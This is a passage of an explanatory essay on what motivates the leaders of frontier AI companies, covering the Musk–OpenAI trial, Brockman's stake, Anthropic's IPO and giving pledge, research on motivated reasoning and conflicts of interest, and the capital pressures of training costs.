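# What motivates the leaders of frontier AI companies, and how to assess claims about their hidden incentives

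## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The usual list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Each has one or a few leaders, meaning founders or chief executives with real say over what it builds and releases. They also publish essays, give interviews and meet heads of government to discuss how dangerous the technology is. How far to trust them depends partly on what motivates them, and observers disagree about that.

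The simplest hostile explanation of these leaders' motives is greed. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a for-profit competitor, made that accusation publicly in the spring of 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. He argued that nobody should trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, with a for-profit AI company. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes testimony in which Brockman agreed that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, free from the need to make money, and that his own stake in its for-profit arm might now be worth more than $20 billion. Brockman's stake is on the record, but the claim that it changed his decisions is an allegation from a competitor.

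Other critics leave personal greed aside and look at who puts up the money. On their account a leader may want to be careful and still be unable to afford it. Jeff Dean, for 27 years one of Google's senior engineers, came close to conceding the point when he left in August 2026 to co-found a research company. As Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported, Dean said that working outside a public company left room for decisions that might not serve its purest financial interests. (Google's parent, Alphabet, is a founding investor in the new venture, so he has not left investors behind.)

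Other critics blame flattery, saying that years of admiration have persuaded these men that they alone can handle the technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI chiefs who issue apocalyptic warnings have "a god complex". Huang sells chips to the AI industry and has his own reasons to dislike such warnings. A last group of critics blames ideas. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) attributes the labs' conduct to an inherited ideology, which would make the leaders less like schemers and more like people acting on a worldview they didn't choose.

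Other writers, by contrast, think the leaders mean what they say. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, also thinks they are sincere, but notes that their beliefs happen to coincide with what would benefit them.

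### The leaders and their companies

Sam Altman runs **OpenAI**, which makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial business and held equity and share rights in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, but he has what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once led (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

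**Anthropic**, which makes Claude, has Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the structure as allowing the founders and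 employees together to overrule the trust.

**Google DeepMind** is a unit of Alphabet with no publicly traded shares of its own, so its leaders are Alphabet executives and are paid by Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and Nobel laureate, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit day to day and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

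**xAI**, Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, a Texas corporation that listed its shares in June 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, through which Musk can choose most of the board. His latest stock awards pay out only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and either settles a million people on Mars or builds enormous data centres in space. But he received the votes attached to those shares immediately, bringing him to 85% control, Kirkham (2026) reported in *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*.

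**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg heads a listed company that he founded, and he controls it through founder shares with extra votes.

Several of these arrangements give leaders control without a matching financial stake. Altman leads a company in which he owns next to nothing. The share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority carries no right to any profit, and Musk can vote stock that he may never be able to sell. Anyone who studies only the leaders' wealth will miss part of what they have to gain or lose.

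### Four terms and one mechanic

A car mechanic's garage pays her forty dollars for each set of brake pads she replaces. A driver comes in with pads about half worn, and she recommends a new set.

The forty dollars is an *incentive*, a reward or penalty that a situation attaches to an action, whether or not the person responds to it. The mechanic has this incentive even on days when she sends drivers home with their old pads. A *motive* is what moves a person to act, whether or not the person is aware of it. The mechanic may want the money, or she may once have seen what a brake failure does to a family car, or both may influence her in proportions she couldn't state. Her pay slip isn't enough to determine which of these is true.

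Altman's case shows that giving up a financial incentive can do little to reassure observers. In the interview that Dina reported, he called his decision to hold no direct equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think that way. He said that money used to motivate him a great deal, but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted interesting, impactful work and to leave a mark. His account deserves weight, but people often know their own motives imperfectly.

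A person has a *conflict of interest* when a secondary interest, such as wealth, could distort a judgement that others trust them to make. A mechanic who works on commission has one because drivers who cannot inspect their own brakes rely on her judgement, even if every recommendation she has ever made was sound. Pointing out the conflict therefore describes her position without accusing her of anything. *Vanity Fair*, which conducted the Altman interview, told its audience that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI. Viewers learned from this that the interviewer had a conflict, but not whether it had softened any of the questions.

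*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning that drifts towards the conclusion a person wants while the person feels impartial. In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. Someone who wants a particular answer searches memory for facts and rules that would support it and, where these fall short, combines them into new beliefs that might. The mechanic remembers the customer whose brake pads gave out a month after she let him go without replacing them, but not the dozens who drove safely for another year. Everything she remembers is true, and she doesn't notice that she has considered only part of what she knows. On a fixed salary, she might have remembered the safe drivers and advised the driver to wait.

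Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits", because they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If the pads were new, the mechanic could not convince herself that they needed replacing. So bias can affect conclusions most when the evidence is thin or mixed, and the evidence for forecasts about future AI systems is especially uncertain.

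In the 1970s psychologists raised an objection, which Kunda took seriously, that a self-serving conclusion may simply look more plausible to someone because of what they already believe. A mechanic who trained at a garage full of neglected cars might see danger in every half-worn brake pad without wanting anything from the driver. An experimenter can change what subjects want and see whether their judgement changes too, but nobody can do that to a chief executive, so it is hard to tell whether a particular leader's judgement comes from motives or prior beliefs.

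Some of the experiments Kunda reviewed also suggest a partial remedy. In a simulated murder trial, people showed less bias if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards made no difference.

### Why a choice can be both deliberate and caused

Leaders can make a decision consciously and still be influenced by money, flattery or culture. Arguments about them often treat conscious choice and these influences as competing explanations.

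Careful thought can still be biased. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan noted that goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence in favour of the result they hope for. A leader may spend months on a decision and write a long memo defending it, yet have leaned one way from the first day. Kahan also warned that motivated reasoning can make people notice it only in their opponents, a warning that applies to the leaders' critics as much as to the leaders.

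A decision that has a cause can still be made for reasons. Everyone's aims have a history, and *cultural formation* is the part that comes from upbringing, reading, training and social circle. In *How to think about the AI gods*, the journalist VandeHei (2026), summarising a book by the reporter Kevin Roose, traces Amodei's fear of catastrophe to the atomic bomb. Amodei used to give every new employee a book about the making of the bomb, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged the United States to build it before Nazi Germany could and later tried to restrain its use. If this is right, the book about the bomb would be a cause of Amodei's beliefs, but it would also give him reasons that he could state, defend, and give up if somebody showed him that the comparison was a bad one.

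It is more useful to ask how a leader's belief responds to evidence and rewards than to ask where it came from. A belief is considered if the leader would change course when good evidence went against it, and would have reached the same view even if the rewards had favoured the opposite one.

### Sincerity, bias and truth

When a mechanic who earns commission says that a car needs new brake pads, a suspicious driver could ask three questions: does the mechanic believe it, did the commission bias her judgment, and are the pads worn out? Almost any combination of answers is possible. She may be honest, biased and right, and a dishonest mechanic who never looked at the brakes may still be right by luck. A second mechanic can answer the third question in a minute with a gauge, without knowing anything about the first one's character.

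Much of the disagreement about AI leaders comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another. Alexander lists the cynical theories about the leaders' warnings, which are that they advertise how powerful the product is, distract from present harms, or prepare the ground for regulatory capture, in this case rules that would shut out smaller competitors. All of these are doubts about sincerity. If one were correct, the leaders would be lying, but AI would be no less dangerous. Alexander's replies also bear on different questions. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, which is evidence that he is sincere. Many researchers with no company affiliation share the fear, which is evidence about whether the fear is justified, regardless of whether the leaders are sincere.

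The leaders of frontier AI companies hold at least two beliefs that public debate tends to treat as one. The first is that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The second is that their own company should be among those building it. Independent researchers support the first without relying on the second, and some people who hold the first have resigned from the labs because they reject the second. The second belief is also the one that brings a leader wealth, influence and a place in history. A leader could be sincere about both beliefs and right about the danger, but still biased about who should be in charge of the technology.

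### Why autumn 2026 sharpened the question

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the advance of their strongest models, and Altman made a similar case in an interview the same weekend. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had just accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and mentioned the work still to do on safety.

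Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic filed to sell its own shares to the public and warned investors in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale in November was the largest initial public offering ever, and the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Mowshowitz also thought the core of its business plan was AI that helps build better AI. Amodei had written in the essay that companies must pursue this process "very carefully, if at all".

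In the forum post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out that the labs had released more powerful models after calling for restraint, and advised people to ignore whatever the labs say about risk. But Amodei had proposed limits for the whole industry, and had not offered to stop alone. A leader who believes that stopping alone would merely hand the lead to someone less careful will keep building, and so will one who wants the revenue, so continued building doesn't show which motive a leader has.

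### Where the views part

The first point of disagreement is how to interpret a belief that profits the person who holds it. Critics who stress greed say the profit explains the belief. Cowen thinks it is too cynical to say that the leaders are in it only for money, which each already has plenty of. He sees Altman, Amodei and Musk as rivals who do not trust one another with so much power. Musk has said openly that he wants control. In October 2025 he told investors in Tesla, his car company, that he worried about building a "robot army" and then losing his position. If the leaders want power, evidence about salaries and share sales leaves out much of their motivation, and a pledge to give away a fortune is weaker evidence of unselfish motives than it seems.

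Alexander's evidence that fear of AI came before the companies is hard to reconcile with the theory that somebody invented it to sell a product. It is consistent with the theory that a worldview formed the leaders, since we would then expect early conviction. It is also of little help in explaining the later belief that one's own lab must be in the race.

The parties also disagree about what would prove good faith. According to rahulxyz, the test is conduct, and the labs have failed it. Defenders reply that a sacrifice which only helps a rival proves nothing about anyone's values. Both sides could be swayed by a case in which a leader gave up something valuable for a stated principle while competitors did not, or refused to make even a small sacrifice for one.

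The last point is how much the individual leader matters. If any plausible successor to Altman or Amodei would face the same investors and rivals and do much the same things, then knowing either man's motives perfectly would help very little in predicting what his company does next.

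## The case that personal wealth drives them

Most claims that an AI leader is motivated by money rest on little more than the size of the leader's fortune. Musk's suit against OpenAI produced better evidence, because his lawyers obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, and questioned him about it under oath. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He accused Brockman and Altman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves when they built a for-profit business on top of the nonprofit.

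### Brockman's billion

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026. Questioned by Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, he agreed that he had put no money into his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm and that it was now worth close to $30 billion, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI's founders had written in its founding documents that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". According to The Information, Molo repeatedly brought up the $30 billion to suggest that greed had displaced that aim.

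Then came the journal. In August 2017 the founders were arguing over how to pay for the research they wanted to do. One plan was a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a bare majority, while Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, would hold 11% each. Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", wondered whether Musk was the leader he would pick, and added: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" With 11% he would have reached that sum once the company was worth about $9 billion, provided later investors did not dilute him. (Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) has the fullest quotation but dates it to August 2018. Musk had left the board by then, so 2017 fits better.)

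The timing looks bad for Brockman. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman wrote the line days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), however, Musk himself had agreed that a for-profit should come next, and the talks failed when his co-founders refused him full control.

Musk's lawyers also relied on Brockman's notes from that November, in which he wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that Brockman was trying to avoid deceiving anyone. In them, he also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The extracts deal with funding, control and honesty, and do not mention Brockman's own fortune. But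 OpenAI chose the extracts, and it did not address the line about $1 billion.

Brockman addressed the entry in court, saying he had faced "a fork in the road" between accepting Musk's terms and breaking with him. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* quotes his reasoning: "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good." He said that with that much, he would not care which option he chose. He described the entry as a way of asking which choice would leave him happy and keen to get out of bed for work.

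If Brockman meant what he said, he considered a billion dollars enough. That partly supports Musk's side, because it implies that money would have influenced his choice if he had had less than a billion. Molo then asked why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI's value through "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Brockman finally conceded that he had not given the money back. According to Sherwood News, he also said that he had asked Altman how to donate and that Altman had said he would get back to him.

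His broader defence was that compensation had been "secondary to the mission". He received the stake in 2018, long before ChatGPT, when he saw no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He also pointed to the nonprofit's holding, then worth about $200 billion. The date of the grant is fair evidence that he did not knowingly take $30 billion, but it is a weaker answer to the journal, because he had a billion-dollar outcome in mind the year before.

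Molo also brought up a much smaller sum. In 2015, while asking the chief executive of Yahoo for a donation, Brockman wrote that he would give $100,000 himself. Brockman acknowledged that he never gave the money, but disputed Molo's suggestion that he had lied.

### The family office and the verdict

In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, of his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. Altman mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, and Birchall warned Musk by email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result of this arrangement". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that when Brockman was asked in court about his loyalty to Altman, he answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."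 He also testified that he and Altman had disclosed the arrangement in 2017 when Musk asked, according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

Altman made this gift in the same year that the founders were deciding how much power Musk should have, so it gave Brockman a financial tie to one side of the dispute. Musk alleges that the gift swayed Brockman.

Brockman also disclosed holdings in OpenAI's suppliers. He owned shares in the chip start-up Cerebras when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it, and OpenAI has since said it will spend heavily on Cerebras chips. Sherwood News reported that he also gained from a deal with CoreWeave, took part in the discussions about such deals, and believed he had told a board member, Shivon Zilis, about his stakes. Molo cited these conflicts of interest as evidence that Brockman was out to enrich himself, though they don't show that OpenAI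 chose its suppliers badly.

No court has ruled on any of this. After two hours, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jury did not reach the merits. The unjust enrichment claim failed because it was filed too late, so the court neither cleared Brockman and Altman nor held them responsible. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

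Even a full verdict might have revealed little about motive. The jurors would have had to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman breached it and profited unjustly. People can profit unjustly without planning to, and a verdict for Altman and Brockman would not have ruled out greed, because greedy people often stay within the law.

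### What Altman and Anthropic's founders own

Altman fits the theory less well than Brockman, because his only known interest in OpenAI is a small one held through Y Combinator. A direct 1% holding would have been worth $8.5 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation during the trial. He testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

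Critics therefore look at what Altman owns elsewhere. He has put hundreds of millions of dollars into Helion, a fusion company in which Brockman also has a stake, and he has backed the chip company Cerebras. If OpenAI buys electricity from Helion and chips from Cerebras, Altman could gain as an investor in its suppliers. He left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. Leaving ended his vote on the board but did not by itself end his financial stake.

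The fortunes of Anthropic's founders are easier to measure, because the company published their holdings when it filed to sell shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists holdings from 232 million to 244 million shares, with Dario Amodei at 240.6 million. These counts include some stock options, which cost money to exercise, so multiplying the counts by the share price slightly overstates the founders' wealth. At the $83 a share that Anthropic set on 18 November 2026, each founder would still be a billionaire after fulfilling the 80% pledge.

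| | One founder with 240 million shares | All seven, with 1.69 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value at $83 a share | $19.9 billion | $140 billion |
| Promised to charity | $15.9 billion | $112 billion |
| Left after giving | $4.0 billion | $28 billion |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. That was little more than 1% of what each held.

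When Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026, *Forbes* estimated each founder's net worth at about $3.7 billion. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) noted that this figure was already out of date. At the offer price, a founder who keeps the pledge in full will be left with slightly more than $3.7 billion. The share price will also still matter to the founders, because a 10% rise from $83 adds about $400 million to the part that each means to keep.

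### How a stake can bias an honest person

A more careful version of the case is that a large stake biases even an honest person's judgement towards whatever protects the stake, through the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. This version doesn't depend on anyone being greedy. Researchers have tested the effect by randomly assigning people a stake in an outcome and observing how their beliefs change.

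*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews experiments they ran with colleagues. Pairs of students read the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave them half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case stood for one real dollar, and delay cost both sides money. If they failed to settle, a real judge's decision in the case would set the payment. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a close guess.

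The plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher than the defendants, though both had read the same papers and had a reason to be accurate. Their roles were assigned at random, so the difference could not have come from what they believed beforehand.

In a follow-up with 94 pairs, the only difference between the groups was whether students learned which side they were on before or after reading the evidence. When they learned it before, their guesses were about $18,600 apart and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% when they learned it after. Much of the bias therefore arose while they were reading. Telling students about the bias did not correct it, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, with 4% of pairs failing to settle, against 35% in a comparison group.

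Those were students playing for a few dollars, but Babcock and Loewenstein also found the pattern among union leaders and school boards who negotiate teachers' pay in Pennsylvania. Both sides named the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average salaries were $711 higher in the districts the unions chose than in those the boards chose.

Auditors are a closer parallel to a company chief, since other people rely on their judgement. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a fictional company and cast some as its buyer or seller and others as auditors for one side. The sellers' auditors publicly valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did. Their private estimates leaned the same way, even though the researchers paid for accuracy, so the auditors seem to have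 believed their own figures rather than just been loyal to a client. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), an earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore on this line of work, put the private gap at 30%. It also described 139 professional auditors who judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

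Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the obvious remedy, making people declare their interests, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could study it up close. Advisers who were paid for the accuracy of the final estimate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate came out high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the estimators knew about this incentive.

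Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Their figures ended up more than a dollar higher than when the conflict was not disclosed. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate to make up for the expected discount, and that disclosing the conflict makes them feel freer to do so. Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it when they had the choice.

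Anthropic has disclosed its founders' holdings in detail. The filing shows that Amodei's stake in the company is worth about $20 billion, but readers have no way to work out how much to discount what he says about it.

### From students to billionaires

None of the experiments showed bias growing in proportion to the stake. So although a few dollars can move a student's estimate by $14,500, it does not follow that $20 billion would move a founder's by far more. The experiments do suggest that people can become biased without a large financial incentive, because taking a side was enough. This weakens the case about wealth in one respect. If a role by itself can produce bias, then Altman's lack of equity does not make him impartial about OpenAI, and money is only one of the things that might be biasing him.

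In some ways, the students in the experiment were better placed to avoid bias than a founder is. They had a fixed set of papers, and a judge had already decided the answer. Nobody can look up whether a model two generations away will be safe, so a founder's biased forecast may go uncorrected for years. Founders also choose their side and then spend years among people who chose it too. On the other hand, they know their subject far better than the students knew Texas injury law, and they have to defend their views to hostile experts. Kunda's review gives some reason to think that having to defend a view reduces bias, if people expect the challenge before they make up their minds.

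The gap between the two groups of students was $14,500 on a scale that ran to $100,000. That is enough to wreck a negotiation, but both sides were still recognisably talking about the same case. Bias of that size might lead a founder to judge a model ready for release a few months too early, but it would not easily turn someone who expected disaster into an enthusiast. The results are also averages across groups, so no experiment of this kind can establish that a particular person, such as Brockman or Amodei, is biased.

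In the follow-up about timing, students who read the evidence before learning their role were much less biased. Amodei was already voicing his fear of AI in 2013, so that fear resembles a guess made before learning one's role. His belief that Anthropic should be building AI became tied to a stake when he co-founded the company in 2021, and he already had that stake for every later decision about when to slow down.

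Amodei seems aware of the problem, at least among his staff. He has reportedly worried that huge financial rewards will make it harder to keep people committed to the mission, and Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes one candidate who admitted they would not be happy. The question may screen out a few people, but warning the students in the bargaining experiments about bias did not reduce it, and candidates can say they would accept the loss without giving anything up.

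The same reasoning applies to Musk, who made the accusation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for him, said that the money at stake in being first may make safety "a secondary consideration". On cross-examination, Russell agreed that the incentive would also apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build the same kind of AI.

### Were they too rich to care?

Cowen objected to the greed theory because the leaders already have plenty of money. But some of them became wealthy after making the decisions that matter most. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in January 2021 to start a company that had no value yet. In the summer of 2017, Brockman was wondering how to reach his first billion dollars. Being rich now may make them harder to tempt in future, but it doesn't show what they wanted then. The objection works better for Musk, who was already rich enough to give OpenAI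 tens of millions of dollars.

The claim that another billion can hardly change a billionaire's life depends on how fast satisfaction levels off as wealth grows. Economists often model satisfaction as the logarithm of wealth, so that equal percentage gains add the same amount for everybody. On that model, going from $4 billion to $20 billion adds as much satisfaction as going from $40,000 to $200,000, since each is a fivefold rise. The extra billions are nearly worthless only if satisfaction levels off faster than that. If it follows −1/*w*, where *w* is wealth, the billionaire's gain is 100,000 times smaller than the other person's.

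No one has measured which curve describes a person with $20 billion. Grant Donnelly and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that those with more than roughly $8 million to $10 million were modestly happier than the less wealthy ones. This suggests the curve is flattening but not yet flat at that level, though those fortunes are more than a thousand times smaller than $20 billion. The survey also measured happiness, and people pursue many things that do not make them happy. Brockman's testimony partly supports the objection, since he said a billion dollars would satisfy him. He has not treated the rest as worthless, but keeping shares takes no effort, and he may not have decided what to do with them.

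### Why fear of catastrophe does not rule out greed

Another defence is that a greedy person who thought AI might kill everyone would stay away from it, because they could not enjoy the money if they were dead. On this argument, leaders who voice that fear and build AI anyway must have some motive other than greed, unless they are lying about the fear.

The argument overlooks what a leader can change by staying out. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is *p* if he stays out and *p* + *d* if he joins in. Let *L* be the value he puts on his own life and *G* the value he puts on the fortune, if he survives to spend it. A completely selfish leader would join in whenever

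*d* × *L* < (1 − *p* − *d*) × *G*.

If a selfish leader believes AI has a 10% chance of killing him even if he stays out, and that his company would add a tenth of a percentage point, he will join if the fortune is worth more to him than about one nine-hundredth of his life. If the initial risk were 50%, that threshold would rise only to about one five-hundredth. A selfish person can therefore be terrified of AI and still want to build it, as long as he thinks others will build it regardless. If his company instead added five percentage points to the original 10%, the threshold would be about one seventeenth, and he might well hesitate.

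So the defence applies only to leaders who believe that their own company makes the danger substantially worse. A leader who believes that his company makes the world safer puts *d* below zero, and then greed and self-preservation would lead him to the same choice. The evidence about *d* is thin and a wealthy founder has strong reasons to want it to be low, and Kunda would expect a motive to distort judgment most under those conditions.

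### Giving it away

The most concrete reply to the charge of greed is the Anthropic founders' pledge to donate most of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January that they had promised 80% of "our wealth", a phrase repeated in the headline of NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. The version in the October filing is narrower, covering 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic", as quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The two amounts are nearly the same while almost all of a founder's money is in Anthropic shares, but they could diverge as founders sell shares and invest elsewhere.

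Neither version of the pledge is binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A lock-up also prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, though some may be released after about six months. Slow giving before late 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about their motives.

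The record of earlier pledges is discouraging. Musk and Zuckerberg have signed the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise most of their wealth to charity, but Fore reported that critics complain most signers have yet to follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to give faster because they feel both the danger and the promise of the technology.

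Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name in the filing are already in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. At the offer price, these shares are worth about $380 million, which is more than he received from selling shares in the offering but only about 2% of his stake. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, went further. A spokesperson said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic holding into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Their example shows that a shareholder could give up the money before the offering instead of promising to do so afterwards.

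If the founders do keep their pledge, each would personally gain four-fifths less from a higher share price. They would still have a reason to want the price to rise, because their charities would own the donated shares. Every extra dollar on the share price would add about $1.35 billion to the sum that the seven could give away. A founder who means to spend that money on saving lives has a generous reason to want Anthropic to grow, and may trust it more readily than a selfish one. The auditors in the experiments leaned towards a client's interest, and a founder could lean towards a charity's in the same way.

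A founder who wanted influence more than luxury would give up very little by keeping the pledge, because giving on this scale is also a form of power. The promised $112 billion equals nearly a fifth of everything Americans gave to charity in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Tuna and Moskovitz set up, has directed about $8 billion since 2014 and is already among the most important funders of AI safety research. Seven founders with fourteen times that amount could decide which causes and which critics of the industry get funded. They would also keep their say at Anthropic. Sataua worked out that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast, and Amodei still votes the shares he has put into donor-advised funds.

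## The case that investors and rivals leave them little choice

On the structural view, a frontier lab would behave much as it does now even if its leader cared nothing for money. A lab that stops raising capital or falls behind its rivals loses customers and researchers, and its leader soon has little say over how anyone builds AI. People who hold this view needn't accuse anyone of greed, because they expect leaders in the same job to make nearly the same decisions whether their character is good or bad.

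### From training costs to release dates

The pressure begins with the cost of training a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that wants to keep its place must spend about eighty times as much after five years. Few start-ups can pay for that from sales, so they turn to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced that its November offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

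A lab needs the money mainly for computing power, which it has to order long before it knows how many customers it will have. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion by the time of the final prospectus, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

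Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due over the same period. Paying the full $900 billion would take thirteen years of revenue at that rate, so the contracts make sense only if the business keeps growing fast.

Growth depends on releasing models that customers prefer to a rival's. If Anthropic held a finished model back for three months, it would still owe about $18 billion, its average for a quarter. It would keep selling its older models, but customers who wanted the best model could buy it elsewhere.

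Anthropic has more slack for now than these sums suggest. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed. The proceeds of the offering bring that to nearly $250 billion, enough to cover more than three years of bills at their current size. The other $830 billion or so of commitments falls due later, and Anthropic would have to grow much larger to pay it. Amodei and his colleagues chose to sign those contracts, so the orders they placed by 2026 will be part of the reason if they find it hard to slow down in 2028.

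### Why both companies speed up

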